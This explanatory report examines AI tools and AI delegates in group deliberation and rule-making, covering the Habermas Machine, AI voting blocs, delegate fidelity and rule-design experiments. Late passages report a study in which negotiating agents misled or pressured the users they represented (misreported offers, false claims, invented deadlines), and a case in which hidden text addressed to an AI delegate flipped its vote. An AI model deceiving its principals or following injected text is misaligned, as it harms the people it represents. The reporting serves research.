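
Participants can try to game the Habermas Machine by misrepresenting what they want. Dev and Eli both prefer Meters, but Allowance wins if everyone is honest. Suppose they both write that Allowance would be even worse than equal hours. The AI then predicts that they would rank Allowance last, and Hours beats Allowance 4–1. Allowance still beats Meters 3–2 and Meters still beats Hours 3–2, so the majorities form a cycle. The Schulze method eliminates Allowance and leaves Meters and Hours tied. Dev and Eli now have a chance of getting Meters, their first choice, but they risk getting Hours, their last, instead of Allowance, their second.

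Changing the voting rule would not remove the problem. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that any rule that always picks one winner from three or more possible winners either gives one voter full control of the outcome or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting their preferences.

Rankings do limit what people can gain by exaggerating. If a tool added up how strongly people liked each statement, Eli could gain by overstating his preferences. In a ranking, he can do no more than put a statement last. But people also influence the drafting model through what they write, and exaggeration may still work there. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which assesses how democratic such systems are, warns that a very extreme opinion might influence the Habermas Machine more than other opinions do. It also judges the system vulnerable to coordinated input, although critiques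 from other members might undo some of the damage. It notes that nobody had fully tested the system's robustness.

The 2024 experiments provide little evidence about whether people would lie to influence the statement, because no policy depended on the answers and participants had little reason to lie. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* acknowledges that the system assumes sincere input and that people might learn to manipulate it through repeated use. Members of a residents' association that used the same tool every year would have many chances to learn. The researchers call for adversarial testing.

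Other designs have other weaknesses. On Polis, an organised campaign could recruit voters to make its side look larger. When a tool produces a set of statements that represents views proportionally, people who expect others to secure a statement for their main view could write only about a narrower concern, hoping to get a statement on that as well.

### Is agreement the right goal?

Suppose Ana thinks nobody should pay for water from a shared well, and Eli thinks heavy users should. Both could endorse the statement "We want to protect the well and treat every household fairly." If the group then cited this consensus to justify installing meters and charging heavy users, it would be claiming an agreement that Ana never gave.

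Critics see this kind of risk in the Habermas Machine's aim. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), Palomo Hernández argues that the system treats agreement as something deliberation has to produce, so a group can't use it to discover that its members' positions are irreconcilable. It also searches for a text that satisfies the preferences people already have, whereas in deliberation people are supposed to work out what their preferences should be by exchanging reasons and answering objections. On this view, high endorsement would not show that deliberation had succeeded, because the participants never deliberated with one another.

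In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) also think the system's name rests on a misreading of Habermas. They say he treated consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion, not as its goal. People have to be open to agreement to argue honestly, but they need not reach it. They call the result "deliberation without citizens" and add that it bypasses the parties, unions and movements through which people exert power together, and gives large technology companies a role in politics.

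*Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, by Volpe, is more sympathetic. Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation, but questions what kind of agreement such a system produces and whether it is morally inclusive. Zaghouani reads Volpe as arguing that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to form their views through communication.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* presents the developers' view. They use "common ground" to mean propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't deeply believe them. A group statement can therefore record that members agree on one point and disagree on another, which prepares them for a vote or a negotiation. The AI's text is a proposal that people can criticise, change or reject. Keeping participants apart also protects them from social pressure, which is an advantage because Deutsch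 and Gerard's students conformed strongly when they felt they belonged to a team.

The developers concede that private mediation gives people little chance to build trust and empathy, and say they don't know whether groups need these to stand by a decision. They warn that aiming for endorsement might produce short, bland statements in much larger groups. For the small groups they studied, the AI wrote statements that outside raters found more informative than the human mediators'.

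Participants read and criticise a statement that draws on everyone's opinions, so they do receive one another's reasons, although the AI selects and words them. The critics are therefore wrong if they mean that no reasons pass between participants. The developers also define common ground in a way that doesn't require the system to hide disagreement, contrary to the critics' charge.

The developers describe what the system could produce, but what it tends to produce depends on its training. The predicting model scores statements by how much each person is likely to agree with them. A statement that names the conflict between Ana and Eli is chosen only if the members are likely to rank it above one that glosses over the conflict. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* notes that a designer could prompt the system to highlight disagreement. That would change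 which statements the AI writes, but not how it chooses between them. Zaghouani would instead require every draft to include a line naming the unresolved conflicts.

More endorsement ratings won't settle the dispute, because the critics don't deny that people endorse the statements. A more useful study would give some groups a tool with Zaghouani's requirement and others a tool without it, let every group adopt a real rule, and measure a year later how many members still accept their group's rule.

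## What changes when an AI has a vote or stands in for a person?

A facilitator or consensus tool can change a rule only if the members accept what it writes. An AI that has its own vote, or that votes as a delegate for an absent resident, can change the result without persuading anyone. Few groups have allowed either, although Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund has given an AI a seat on its board.

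### Three seats out of nine

A member's voting power is the chance that their vote is pivotal, meaning that it decides the outcome. Suppose the residents' association grows and elects a committee of nine, which adopts a rule if at least five members vote for it. A member's vote is pivotal when the other eight split 4–4. If each of the eight is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the rest, there are 2⁸ = 256 equally likely ways for them to vote, and 70 of these are 4–4 splits. Each member's voting power is therefore 70/256, or about 0.27.

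Suppose that three seats go to copies of one AI model, which always vote together. A rule then needs yes votes from at least two of the six people if the bloc supports it, and from at least five if the bloc opposes it. The bloc is therefore pivotal when two, three or four people vote yes, which happens in 15 + 20 + 15 = 50 of the 64 possible cases. Its voting power is 50/64, or about 0.78.

A person on this committee is pivotal when the bloc and the other five people cast exactly four yes votes in total. That takes exactly one yes vote from the five if the bloc votes yes, and exactly four if it votes no. In either case, the chance of being pivotal is 5/32, or about 0.16. Each person still has one vote in nine but has lost more than two-fifths of their power. The bloc has five times as much power as a person, with only three times as many votes.

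These figures depend heavily on the assumption that people vote independently and are evenly split.

| How the six people vote | Chance that the AI bloc is pivotal |
|---|---|
| Independently, each equally likely to vote yes or no | 78% |
| Independently, each 70% likely to vote yes | 57% |
| Three always vote together, the other three independently | 50% |
| All six always agree | 0% |
| Two camps of three that always oppose each other | 100% |

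So the same three seats could decide the outcome in a divided village but have no effect in a united one. The bloc's power to decide a vote also differs from its influence on the result. If the bloc always sided with the majority of the six people, it would still hold the deciding votes in 78 per cent of cases in the first row, but it would affect the result only by breaking ties.

The three AI copies might not always agree, and if they voted independently, each would have a power of 0.27, like everyone else. Copies of one model that read the same papers will probably agree much more often than independent voters would, and even different models may make the same mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked panels of three to seven AI judges to decide which of two AI debaters was defending a true claim about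 science or technology. No way of combining the judges' opinions significantly raised accuracy, even with more judges. Among human judges, weighted voting raised it from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Shared errors would explain why extra AI judges added so little, though the experiment doesn't prove this.

*Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) uses a unanimous rule for committees of AI models that check computer code, partly because of concern about shared errors. On the residents' committee, unanimity would give the bloc and each person the same power, 1/64, so the three copies would count as a single member. But the AI could then block any change by itself, which would favour the association's existing rule.

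### Outvoted by two AI teammates

In early experiments with AI voters, researchers could not rely on the AI to hold a conversation, so in *Competent but Rigid* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) a hidden person operated it. The AI and two participants ranked three English essays together, and the AI could discuss and vote on equal terms. Participants valued what it said, but it still played a secondary role.

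Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) then studied people whom AI teammates could outvote. According to Psychology Today's *When AI Overrules You* (2025), 175 engineering undergraduates each worked through 30 rounds of designing a bridge with two AI teammates. In each round, each member proposed a change, and the team voted on the proposals. The team made the change that won a majority, then saw whether the bridge got better or worse. The researchers varied how well the AI teammates performed and whether they sided with or against the student.

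Students who lost the vote did not react very negatively if the decision turned out well. Their self-confidence rose and fell, but not according to whether the team's choice was better or worse than their own. A single AI that was often wrong could significantly harm the team's performance. It could decide the result whenever the other two members disagreed, though it couldn't outvote them when they agreed.

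These findings are of limited use for understanding how groups choose rules, because the students soon learned whether a decision had been good. If a bloc of AIs outvotes residents on water meters, the residents may never find out who was right, and some would lose water even if the rule worked as intended. The AI teammates were also older models, and current ones would probably be the weak member of a team less often.

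### How a delegate learns what to say

In much of the newer research, the AI votes on behalf of a person instead of for itself. Habermolt, a platform where people can send AI delegates to discussions, had 159 agents and 140 discussions when its developers reported on it in May 2026.

An agent on the Habermolt platform first interviews its user and writes what it learns into a text file, which serves as its memory. On a schedule the user sets, it looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges it knows enough about the user's views. In each one, it writes a short opinion, may propose a consensus statement, and ranks all the statements the agents have proposed. The platform uses the Schulze method to pick the winner. If another agent adds a statement later, the platform places it in the middle of each existing ranking until the agents reconsider. Users can also send their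 agent to a particular discussion, and it interviews them about that topic before joining.

Agents that worked from memory alone tended to write similar opinions. *Habermolt* reports an average similarity of opinions within a discussion of 0.745 for these agents, compared with 0.649 for agents that had interviewed their user on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Opinions were just as similar (0.747) among agents that users ran on other systems, probably with a wider range of models, and a longer memory did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions were based on topic interviews, and those users had chosen to be interviewed, so the interviews may not explain the whole difference.

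An interview can also change the view it is meant to record. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, an article by Low and Duys, two of Habermolt's developers, gives the example of a ban on social media for children under 15. A parent will lean towards the ban if the agent asks about children's mental health, but may lean against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

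A weekly email shows users an action that may have misrepresented them, so that they can correct it. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform had ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied with how their agents represented them, but nobody knows how many had checked.

Users made few recorded corrections, about half of them prompted by a special email, but these suggest what the agent gets wrong. Users softened claims, for example by changing a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. They added considerations that the agent had left out, and one asked for simpler language. The platform instructs the agent to state a clear position and forbids it to hedge or present both sides, which may have caused some of these problems. A resident who would accept meters if large families got a discount could easily end up with a delegate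 that supports meters without that condition.

### Checking a delegate against its person

An AI delegate's fidelity is how closely its positions match those the person it represents would take. The simplest check is to compare votes. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) defines individual fidelity as agreement between the vote a model generates for a person and the vote that person reported, and measures it as the share of people whose two votes match.

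People don't always agree with themselves, so some researchers adjust for this:

normalised accuracy = share of answers the agent gets right ÷ share of answers the person repeats two weeks later

If a resident gives the same answers to 80 per cent of questions when asked again, and the agent matches 60 per cent of their answers, the agent's score is 0.75. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites research in which agents built from interviews scored 0.83 on a general social survey, while agents given only demographic facts scored 0.74. Agents scored 0.66 on economic games, where people make choices about money. Dividing up water is probably more like those games than like most survey questions.

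An AI delegate can have high accuracy even if it captures little about the particular person it represents. If 80 of 100 households want to fix a leaking pipe first, a delegate that always votes for the pipe will be right for 80 of them. Correlation is a better test because it measures whether the agents' answers differ between people in the way the people's own answers do. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a large study in which each agent was given one person's answers to more than 500 questions. These agents had an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for agents given only demographic facts, and their average correlation with the people they represented was 0.20. Such a delegate would represent a typical resident fairly well, but it would be most likely to get the vote wrong for a resident with unusual views.

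A delegate's fidelity can also depend on who writes the proposal. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, a political scientist gave Claude Opus 4.5 an outline of his views on how companies should be run and asked how he should vote on a shareholder proposal about Microsoft and human rights. It recommended voting no, for the reasons he would have given. He then used text hidden from human readers to tell the AI that major investors supported the proposal, and it switched to yes. He tested one proposal, and he notes that advanced models often detect hidden text. But someone drafting a water rule could also win over delegates with ordinary sentences aimed at them rather than at residents, so a test on neutrally worded proposals may overstate how faithful a delegate will be. He suggests warning users when small wording changes would reverse their delegate's vote.

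### Agreement among simulated people

Researchers often test groups of AI delegates on personas, fictional people whom a language model plays. This is cheap and lets researchers run thousands of discussions, but a persona's agreement doesn't mean that any real person agrees.

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (November 2026), Anthis, Burke and colleagues used AI delegates, called "pluralistic agents", to represent both personas and real people. Each agent interviews the person or persona it represents, then joins a text discussion in which every agent sends one message per round. A separate AI, the Policy Writer, drafts a policy and revises it as the discussion goes on.

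In the first experiment, the researchers created 368 personas from character sketches and ran 1,000 discussions about rules for large groups of AI agents. Each discussion included delegates for five personas. Every persona separately named the rule it most wanted, then judged its own group's policy and one from a group in which it had no delegate.

| Personas' judgements | Own group's policy | Another group's policy |
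|---|---|---|
| Contained the rule the persona most wanted | 90% | 69% |
| How well it represented the persona's perspective (1 to 5) | 4.65 | 3.97 |

Personas found more of what they wanted in their own group's policy than in other groups' policies, though the test did not require them to identify which policy was theirs. The difference of about 22 percentage points is the better measure of the delegate's effect, because personas also found their favourite rule in most policies that their delegate had no part in. The policies had a lot in common, with 916 of the 1,000 requiring human approval for some kinds of action. The agents also reached agreement so easily that every discussion ended at the earliest point allowed.

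AI agents that stand in for people may agree more often than those people would. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) used records of groups of people working on a logic puzzle and gave each agent one participant's initial answer. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, the people all ended with the same answer 51.1 per cent of the time. The agents did so 85.2 per cent of the time, or 95.6 per cent with the model's reasoning mode on. When Shao changed the puzzle's surface details, the agents in reasoning mode agreed on a wrong answer in 74 per cent of all groups.

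Agents may also agree on something that the people they represent would reject. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, recreated a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They built 498 agents from the survey records of real respondents and ran the simulation with six models. In the real panel, support for resuming rose from 57.0 to 59.2 per cent, but with all six models a majority of the agents ended up against it. The results were broadly similar when the agents could not see one another's messages, so much of the change in their views had little to do with the discussion. The records held only five facts about each respondent, such as age and party, so agents that had interviewed the people they represent might do better.

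### What makes one delegate more influential than another

Anthis and colleagues' personas had found it too easy to agree on written rules, so the researchers gave them something to compete over. In the next experiments, five agents divided a budget among four priorities. The researchers scored how close the result was to each persona's own preference:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two sets of shares)

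If a persona wants to split a budget 40/30/20/10 and the group chooses 25/25/25/25, the differences add up to 40, and subtracting half of that from 100 gives a similarity of 80. In 6,000 discussions between agents running on Gemini models, the split a persona wanted had an average similarity of 75.0 to the one its own group chose and 68.8 to those chosen by other groups on the same topic. Having a delegate in the group therefore brought the budget about 6.2 points closer to what the persona wanted.

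The instructions a persona gave its delegate also mattered. Every ten extra words per message added 0.36 points, and each step down a ten-point scale of cooperativeness added 0.34. At those rates, telling a delegate to write 100 words instead of 5 would add a little over 3 points, about half as much as having a delegate at all. Telling it to be as uncooperative as possible instead of as cooperative as possible would add about the same. Stating the persona's preferred figures added 2.5 points, and exaggerating them added nothing more. The agent that spoke last in each round did better than the one that spoke first. In a similar experiment with models from five companies, Claude Opus 5 had more influence than the others, so residents who could afford a better model might get more of what they wanted.

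Once members knew about this, they could all give their delegates the same instructions, and the discussion might become longer and less cooperative without helping anyone. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) treats a related problem as a game in which people choose strategically what to reveal to their AI representative. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent can speak but haven't tested this.

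They tested the process on 746 people in the United States. Each person took part in three budget decisions on AI policy, in random order. In one they joined the discussion themselves, in another an agent interviewed them and acted as their delegate, and in the third a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Asked to compare the three, people rated taking part directly 7.6 out of 10 on average, having a delegate 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. The paper's headline figure, based on a questionnaire after each process, is that delegates recovered 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part directly. When people compared the three processes, the figure was about 58 per cent.

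Participants generally said that their agent had represented them accurately. But the other members of each discussion were AI agents playing personas, even when the participant took part directly, so the experiment did not test whether several real people would accept a rule their delegates had agreed on.

### Many delegates, one model

If three absent committee members send delegates that run on the same model, the delegates could act like the AI bloc, even though each is supposed to represent a different person. Liquid democracy could concentrate votes further, because it lets people pass their vote to someone they trust, who can pass it on again. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) warns that one capable AI agent could collect a great many votes this way.

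A common argument for AI delegates is that an absent person otherwise has no vote. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises a theoretical study of participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. Artificial delegates that had learned how absent voters usually voted produced results close to those with full turnout, and minorities got what they wanted more often. This benefit depends on the delegates voting as the absent people would. Suppose six committee members are present and oppose meters 4–2. If the three absent members also oppose meters but their delegates share a bias in favour, the meters win 5–4. Without the delegates, the meters would have lost, as the absent members wanted.

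The voting rule can reduce the damage. *Generative AI voting* (2026) used more than 50,000 AI-generated voters to emulate 363 real elections. The AI's choices were less consistent on complicated ballots than in simple majority votes. Proportional methods such as equal shares, which gives each voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects, produced fairer results for people and represented likely abstainers better. This helps when a group can fund several projects, but not when it must adopt a single rule, as when the residents decide between meters and equal hours.

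Using a variety of models is another possible safeguard, but Habermolt's externally run agents were similar to one another, which suggests that variety may not be enough. From the limited evidence so far, asking each person about the topic before their delegate votes looks more promising.

### Learning by taking part

A resident who sends an AI delegate doesn't hear a neighbour explain what happened when the well ran dry. Low and Duys accept that much of deliberation's value is in the process, and that people who always send an agent may lose the skill of arguing things through. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) notes that delegating shared tasks can also disrupt people's awareness of one another, which they use to coordinate and work out what others intend.

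Anthis and colleagues' results suggest that people don't miss all the effects of a discussion when an agent represents them. Participants changed their own preferred budget by 15.4 percentage points on average after joining the discussion, and by 13.9 after an agent had represented them. But some people would have given different figures the second time anyway, and changing their minds doesn't necessarily mean they learned something. The interview alone could also have led people to reconsider.

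Low and Duys reply that delegates are meant for discussions people could not otherwise join, not to replace people who already take part. That reply is convincing for a resident who works nights, but less so for one who used to attend and now finds it easier to send an agent. A group can't easily offer delegates to people who are unable to attend without also tempting those who could.

### Consent to a compromise

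Suppose Ana thinks that nobody should pay for water, and her delegate accepts charges for heavy users in return for a free basic allowance. The delegate might have predicted correctly that she would prefer this to meters for everyone. But Low and Duys acknowledge the objection that predicting what someone would prefer is very different from having a mandate to act for them. Ana might have wanted to vote against both rules, even if that meant losing. Her delegate might also get her a poor bargain. In Godazgar and colleagues' experiment, groups offered much less to players shown as AI, even when the AI supposedly acted for a person.

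The obvious solution is for the delegate to first ask the person it represents. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 11,200 negotiations between pairs of AI agents, covering seven games and eight models. In some negotiations, a language model played a user. The agent could consult this user and needed the user's approval for the final deal. Agents with a user earned 13.7 per cent more on average than those without one, and about half of that gain came from consulting the user at the start.

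In 14.3 per cent of games, however, agents misled or unduly pressured the user they represented. They misreported offers, claimed to have done things they hadn't, or invented deadlines. They still did this when the user sent only neutral stock replies. The behaviour was unrelated to how good a deal the agent got, so a user could not have detected it from the result. The users were simulated, and real people might ask more or fewer questions.

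Users in Pan and colleagues' study couldn't see the messages between the agents, so they had to rely on their own agent's account. The residents' association could avoid this problem by sending the text of the proposed rule directly to Ana and waiting for her answer before counting her vote. On Habermolt, she could edit her delegate's position afterwards and the platform would recalculate the result, but by then the association might already have installed the meters.

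## Can AI change which rules a group adopts in experiments?

In most of the experiments so far, people gave opinions, rated statements or divided money once. Few experiments ended with a group adopting a rule that its members then had to follow. In the best-known one that did, the AI wrote a rule but did not speak or vote. People who had tried the rule voted on whether to keep it.

### A rule designed to win votes

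In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI system to design a rule for sharing the returns on a common fund. People played in groups of four. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received an equal amount each, between 2 and 10. Players privately decided how many coins to put into the fund and kept the rest. The researchers multiplied the fund by 1.6, and a redistribution rule determined how much each player got back.

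Suppose Eli receives 10 coins, and Ana, Ben and Chloe receive 4 each. Eli puts in half of his coins and the others put in all of theirs. This makes a fund of 17 coins, which then grows to 27.2. The researchers compared the AI's rule with three standard rules, which would divide this fund as follows.

| Rule | Eli gets back | Each of the others gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
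| In proportion to the coins each player put in | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| In proportion to the fraction of their own coins each player put in | 3.9 | 7.8 |

A rule also affects how much people contribute. Under equal shares, every player has the usual reason to free-ride in a public goods game, and real players gradually contributed less. Under the second rule, each player gets back 1.6 times what they put in, so everyone has a reason to contribute, but Eli stays well ahead. Under the third, Eli would have ended with 10 coins if he contributed nothing, but only 8.9 (the 5 he kept plus 3.9) if he contributed half. Richer players in the experiment contributed less under this rule when the others had little, which left less to share.

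The researchers developed the AI's rule in a repeated cycle:

1. They collected records of people playing the game under various rules.
2. They trained neural networks to imitate how these people contributed, and fitted a simple model of how they voted.
3. Another network, the rule designer, set the payouts in simulated games with the artificial players. Reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, adjusted it to win more of their votes.
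4. New groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival, then voted for the one they wanted to play under again.
5. The researchers used the new data to improve the artificial players, and began again.

The voting model had the same form as the Habermas Machine's formula for predicting preferences:

P(vote for A) = 1 / (1 + e^−1.4(R_A − R_B))

Here R_A is the player's total payout under rule A over ten rounds, divided by the number of coins the player receives per round. If rule A pays Ana 4 coins more than rule B in total, R_A is 1 higher than R_B and the predicted chance that she votes for A is about 80 per cent. One extra coin raises R by 0.25 for Ana but 0.1 for Eli, and there are three players like Ana. The rule designer could therefore win more votes by favouring the poorer players, as long as Eli kept contributing.

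### How people voted

| Rival to the AI's rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins put in | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction put in | 54.5% |
| Rule by an AI trained on artificial players who only maximised their earnings | 57.2% |
| Decisions by trained human referees | 62.4% |

The winning rule broadly rewarded players according to the fraction of their own coins they contributed, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. This helped players who started with less and penalised free-riders. The rule's lead over the third standard rule came from groups where players started with equal or moderately unequal amounts. In the most unequal groups it won 47.4 per cent of the votes, which was not reliably different from half.

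The human referees were 61 former players who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They were less willing than the AI to give the richer player a low payout, and they rewarded poorer players too little for contributing most of what they had. The AI trained on purely self-interested artificial players made the opposite mistake by paying mainly the three poorer players when players started with unequal amounts. The richer player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off.

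The AI influenced these votes only through what its rule did, since there was no discussion in which it could argue or apply social pressure. In an earlier version of the paper, Koster and colleagues explain that players saw the two rules as "referee A" and "referee B". Players learned how the rules worked by playing. The experiment is good evidence that an AI can write a rule people prefer to one applied by other people, at least in a simple game, but it doesn't test whether an AI can talk a group into a rule. Koster and colleagues add that players might have preferred the human referees if they had known which was which.

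In the main experiments, a lottery decided which rule applied to the last four rounds, although the paper describes the votes as majority elections. Each rule's chance matched its share of the group's votes, so a rule with three of the four votes had a 75 per cent chance. The percentages for the first four rivals are therefore also the average chance that a group ended up with the AI's rule instead of the rival, which makes the AI's influence unusually easy to measure. These percentages don't show how many groups would have adopted the AI's rule by majority vote. The researchers also put the AI's rule on every ballot, whereas a residents' association might never consider it.

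Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a system that maximises votes can sacrifice a minority. In their game, the richer player was outnumbered but had some protection because the others needed that player's money. A poor minority would not have that protection. Koster and colleagues suggest building safeguards for minorities into the AI's objective. They present the method as a way to research policies, and elected people would still decide which ones to use.

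Later work made the method less dependent on the researchers' own ideas. In *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) describe a version that starts from a random rule. People play under it and vote, the AI uses the results to design a better rule, and new people try that one. After about seven cycles, the resulting rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people. But Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants who know their behaviour will train the AI could change how they play to influence the final rule.

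People can also improve a rule that an AI has learned. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour on a common pool resource problem* (2024) describes a game in which players share a resource. An AI trained to maximise players' total earnings learned to be more generous when the resource was plentiful and to temporarily give less to players who failed to contribute. The researchers studied what it did and wrote a version of its rule that they could explain, which performed about as well and was more popular with players.

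### People and an AI member choosing a rule together

A more direct test would have groups with an AI member discuss and choose a binding rule, such as fines for free-riders in a public goods game, and compare their choices with those of groups without the AI. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

Several experiments come close to testing whether AI can change which rules a group adopts, but none fully does. Koster and colleagues' players voted on binding rules but didn't discuss them. Groups using the Habermas Machine ranked texts written by an AI, but those texts weren't binding. In Parisi and colleagues' experiments, AI facilitators joined live discussions about real money, but each group decided how to divide it once instead of choosing a standing rule. Mutzner and colleagues had people play a public goods game with a bot, but under a fixed rule.

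The largest mixed groups were in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), where groups of 20 players, including five, ten or fifteen AI agents, repeatedly chose between roads. The groups did not choose a rule, but the experiment had eight groups for each number of agents. Studies of rule choice especially need enough groups, because a group that adopts one rule provides only one result, however many members it has.

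In one possible experiment, three people would discuss whether to adopt fines with a non-voting fourth participant, then decide by majority. The fourth participant could be a person, an AI told to argue for fines, an AI told to argue against them, or an AI with no assigned position. If half of the groups would normally adopt fines and an AI raised this to 70 per cent, researchers would need about 93 groups per condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The four conditions would require about 1,200 people. Koster and colleagues and the Habermas Machine's developers each recruited several times that number, so sample size is not a serious obstacle. Votes by real regulators produce binding rules, but researchers can't rerun them without the AI to measure its effect.

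### Why groups of AI agents are a poor substitute

Rule-choice experiments are much cheaper to run with AI agents alone but, as with discussions between simulated personas, the results may not hold for people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared AI agents with a human experiment in which letting players punish one another raised contributions to a common fund by about 12 tokens in the final round. Among the AI agents, allowing punishment lowered contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Rejecting punishment might therefore be sensible for a group of these agents but a mistake for a group of people.

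In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven AI agents each choose, in every one of 15 rounds, between a public goods game with sanctions (fines and rewards) and one without. In the human experiment that inspired the study, 92.9 per cent of people were choosing the version with sanctions by the end. Over the whole game, agents running on Llama 3.3 70B chose it 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for agents running on o1-mini, an early reasoning model. All the models, including those that chose sanctions as people did, rewarded more often than they punished, whereas people punished more often. These models are now old, so the differences between them may not apply to current ones.

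The study did not measure any agent's influence on a shared rule, because the agents neither talked nor voted as a group. They could see what others had chosen and earned, and may have copied them. To measure this kind of influence, the researchers would have had to control one agent's choices and observe how the others responded.

### Lobbying and drafting among agents

*Project Sid* (2024), a report by the company Altera, describes AI agents in the video game Minecraft that could change a tax law that applied to them. Twenty-five agents owed a regular tax of 20 per cent of their possessions. Three others lobbied for higher taxes in some runs and lower taxes in others. An agent acting as election manager turned everyone's comments into proposed amendments, and the 25 taxpayers voted on them. The new law took effect halfway through each run.

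In one run with anti-tax lobbyists, the tax rate fell to between 5 and 10 per cent, and average payments fell from about 20 to 9 per cent. Pro-tax lobbyists had the opposite effect. When the researchers kept the law unchanged despite the agents' feedback, payments stayed the same, which suggests that the lobbying affected payments mainly by changing the law.

*Project Sid* measured the combined effect of the three lobbyists, not the effect of any one of them. Every condition had lobbyists on one side or the other, so the results show the difference between two campaigns but not what the taxpayers would have chosen without lobbyists. Each condition had only four runs. The lobbyists could also comment directly to the election manager, so they may have influenced the wording of the amendments as well as the voters.

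*NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) came closer to comparing individual agents. Its mixed groups had ten agents, each running on a different model, and considered dilemmas such as a collision involving a self-driving car. In each round, every agent proposed a law and argued for it, then voted for one proposal, which could be its own. Agents scored points when their proposals won.

Of the 120 rounds, 90 produced a winner. If all ten agents had been equally successful, each would have won about nine. The DeepSeek-R1 agent won 21 and the Llama 2 agent won 16, while the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 agents won one each. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

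These counts measure each agent's success as an author, not its influence. Hota and Jokinen never removed an agent to see what the others would have adopted. They also did not check whether competing proposals differed in substance or only in wording, so without DeepSeek-R1 the group might have adopted nearly the same law from another agent. The laws' only consequences for the agents were the points they earned.

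### Laws that agents have to live under

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) used a simulation called GovSim-SelfGovern in which agents could write laws that took effect. Five agents fished from one lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needed seven units of fish per round. After each round, the remaining fish doubled, up to the lake's capacity. The laws were short computer programs that could limit catches, share savings or expel a member. The software tested each proposal and showed the agents a preview of its effects. If a majority approved the law, it ran automatically in every later round.

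A run counted as a success if it lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if the agents had expelled someone. Each percentage below comes from 40 runs, five with each of eight models.

| Lake | Sustainable catch per round by the end (35 needed) | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinking | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too small for five | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

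Nine more runs succeeded in the abundant lake when agents made laws, a gain of 22.5 percentage points. The gain was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.035), but not after Rehm corrected for six comparisons (p = 0.211). In the smallest lake, which could feed only four agents, laws made no significant difference. Agents often proposed expelling members but nearly always voted against it. Letting the agents reason at greater length raised success in the smallest lake to 27.5 per cent, as did starting them with a shared reserve of fish.

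In one version of the smallest lake, Rehm let a single agent enact laws without a vote. Every proposed expulsion became law, compared with 3.4 per cent under majority voting. The success rate was 15 per cent, not significantly better than with voting. Of the experiments with AI-only groups, this comes closest to measuring an individual agent's influence on the rules. But it measures the effect of abolishing the vote, rather than how much one agent's arguments or proposals change the outcome in a group that keeps voting.

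*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment that varied the leader's character. Leaders proposed policies for a similar shared resource, but every agent still chose its own catch. In one set of runs with eight GPT-4o agents, groups with a permanent leader who valued everyone's reward lasted an average of 5.8 of the six cycles, compared with 1.1 for groups with a competitive leader. However, the competitive leader alone took nearly 35 units per cycle, when all eight agents could sustainably take about 50 between them, so its own catch may have mattered more than its policies.

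Faulkner and colleagues measured social influence by how often agents mentioned one another or invited one another to speak. In groups with one leader of each type, competitive candidates did not differ significantly on these measures from candidates who valued the group's reward. Competitive candidates nonetheless often received no votes, so being mentioned is a poor guide to whose policy a group adopts.

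The strongest evidence in Rehm's study is about how the ballot presented a law. Rehm took one law that expelled a member and changed only when the expulsion would happen. When it was immediate, the preview named the agent who would be expelled, and 8.3 per cent of ballots approved the law. When it was due in a later round, the preview named nobody, and 54.7 per cent approved. If five agents voted independently at those rates, the law would pass in about 1 of 200 votes with immediate expulsion and 118 of 200 with delayed expulsion. The difference remained when agents were shown the full program, which plainly included the expulsion.

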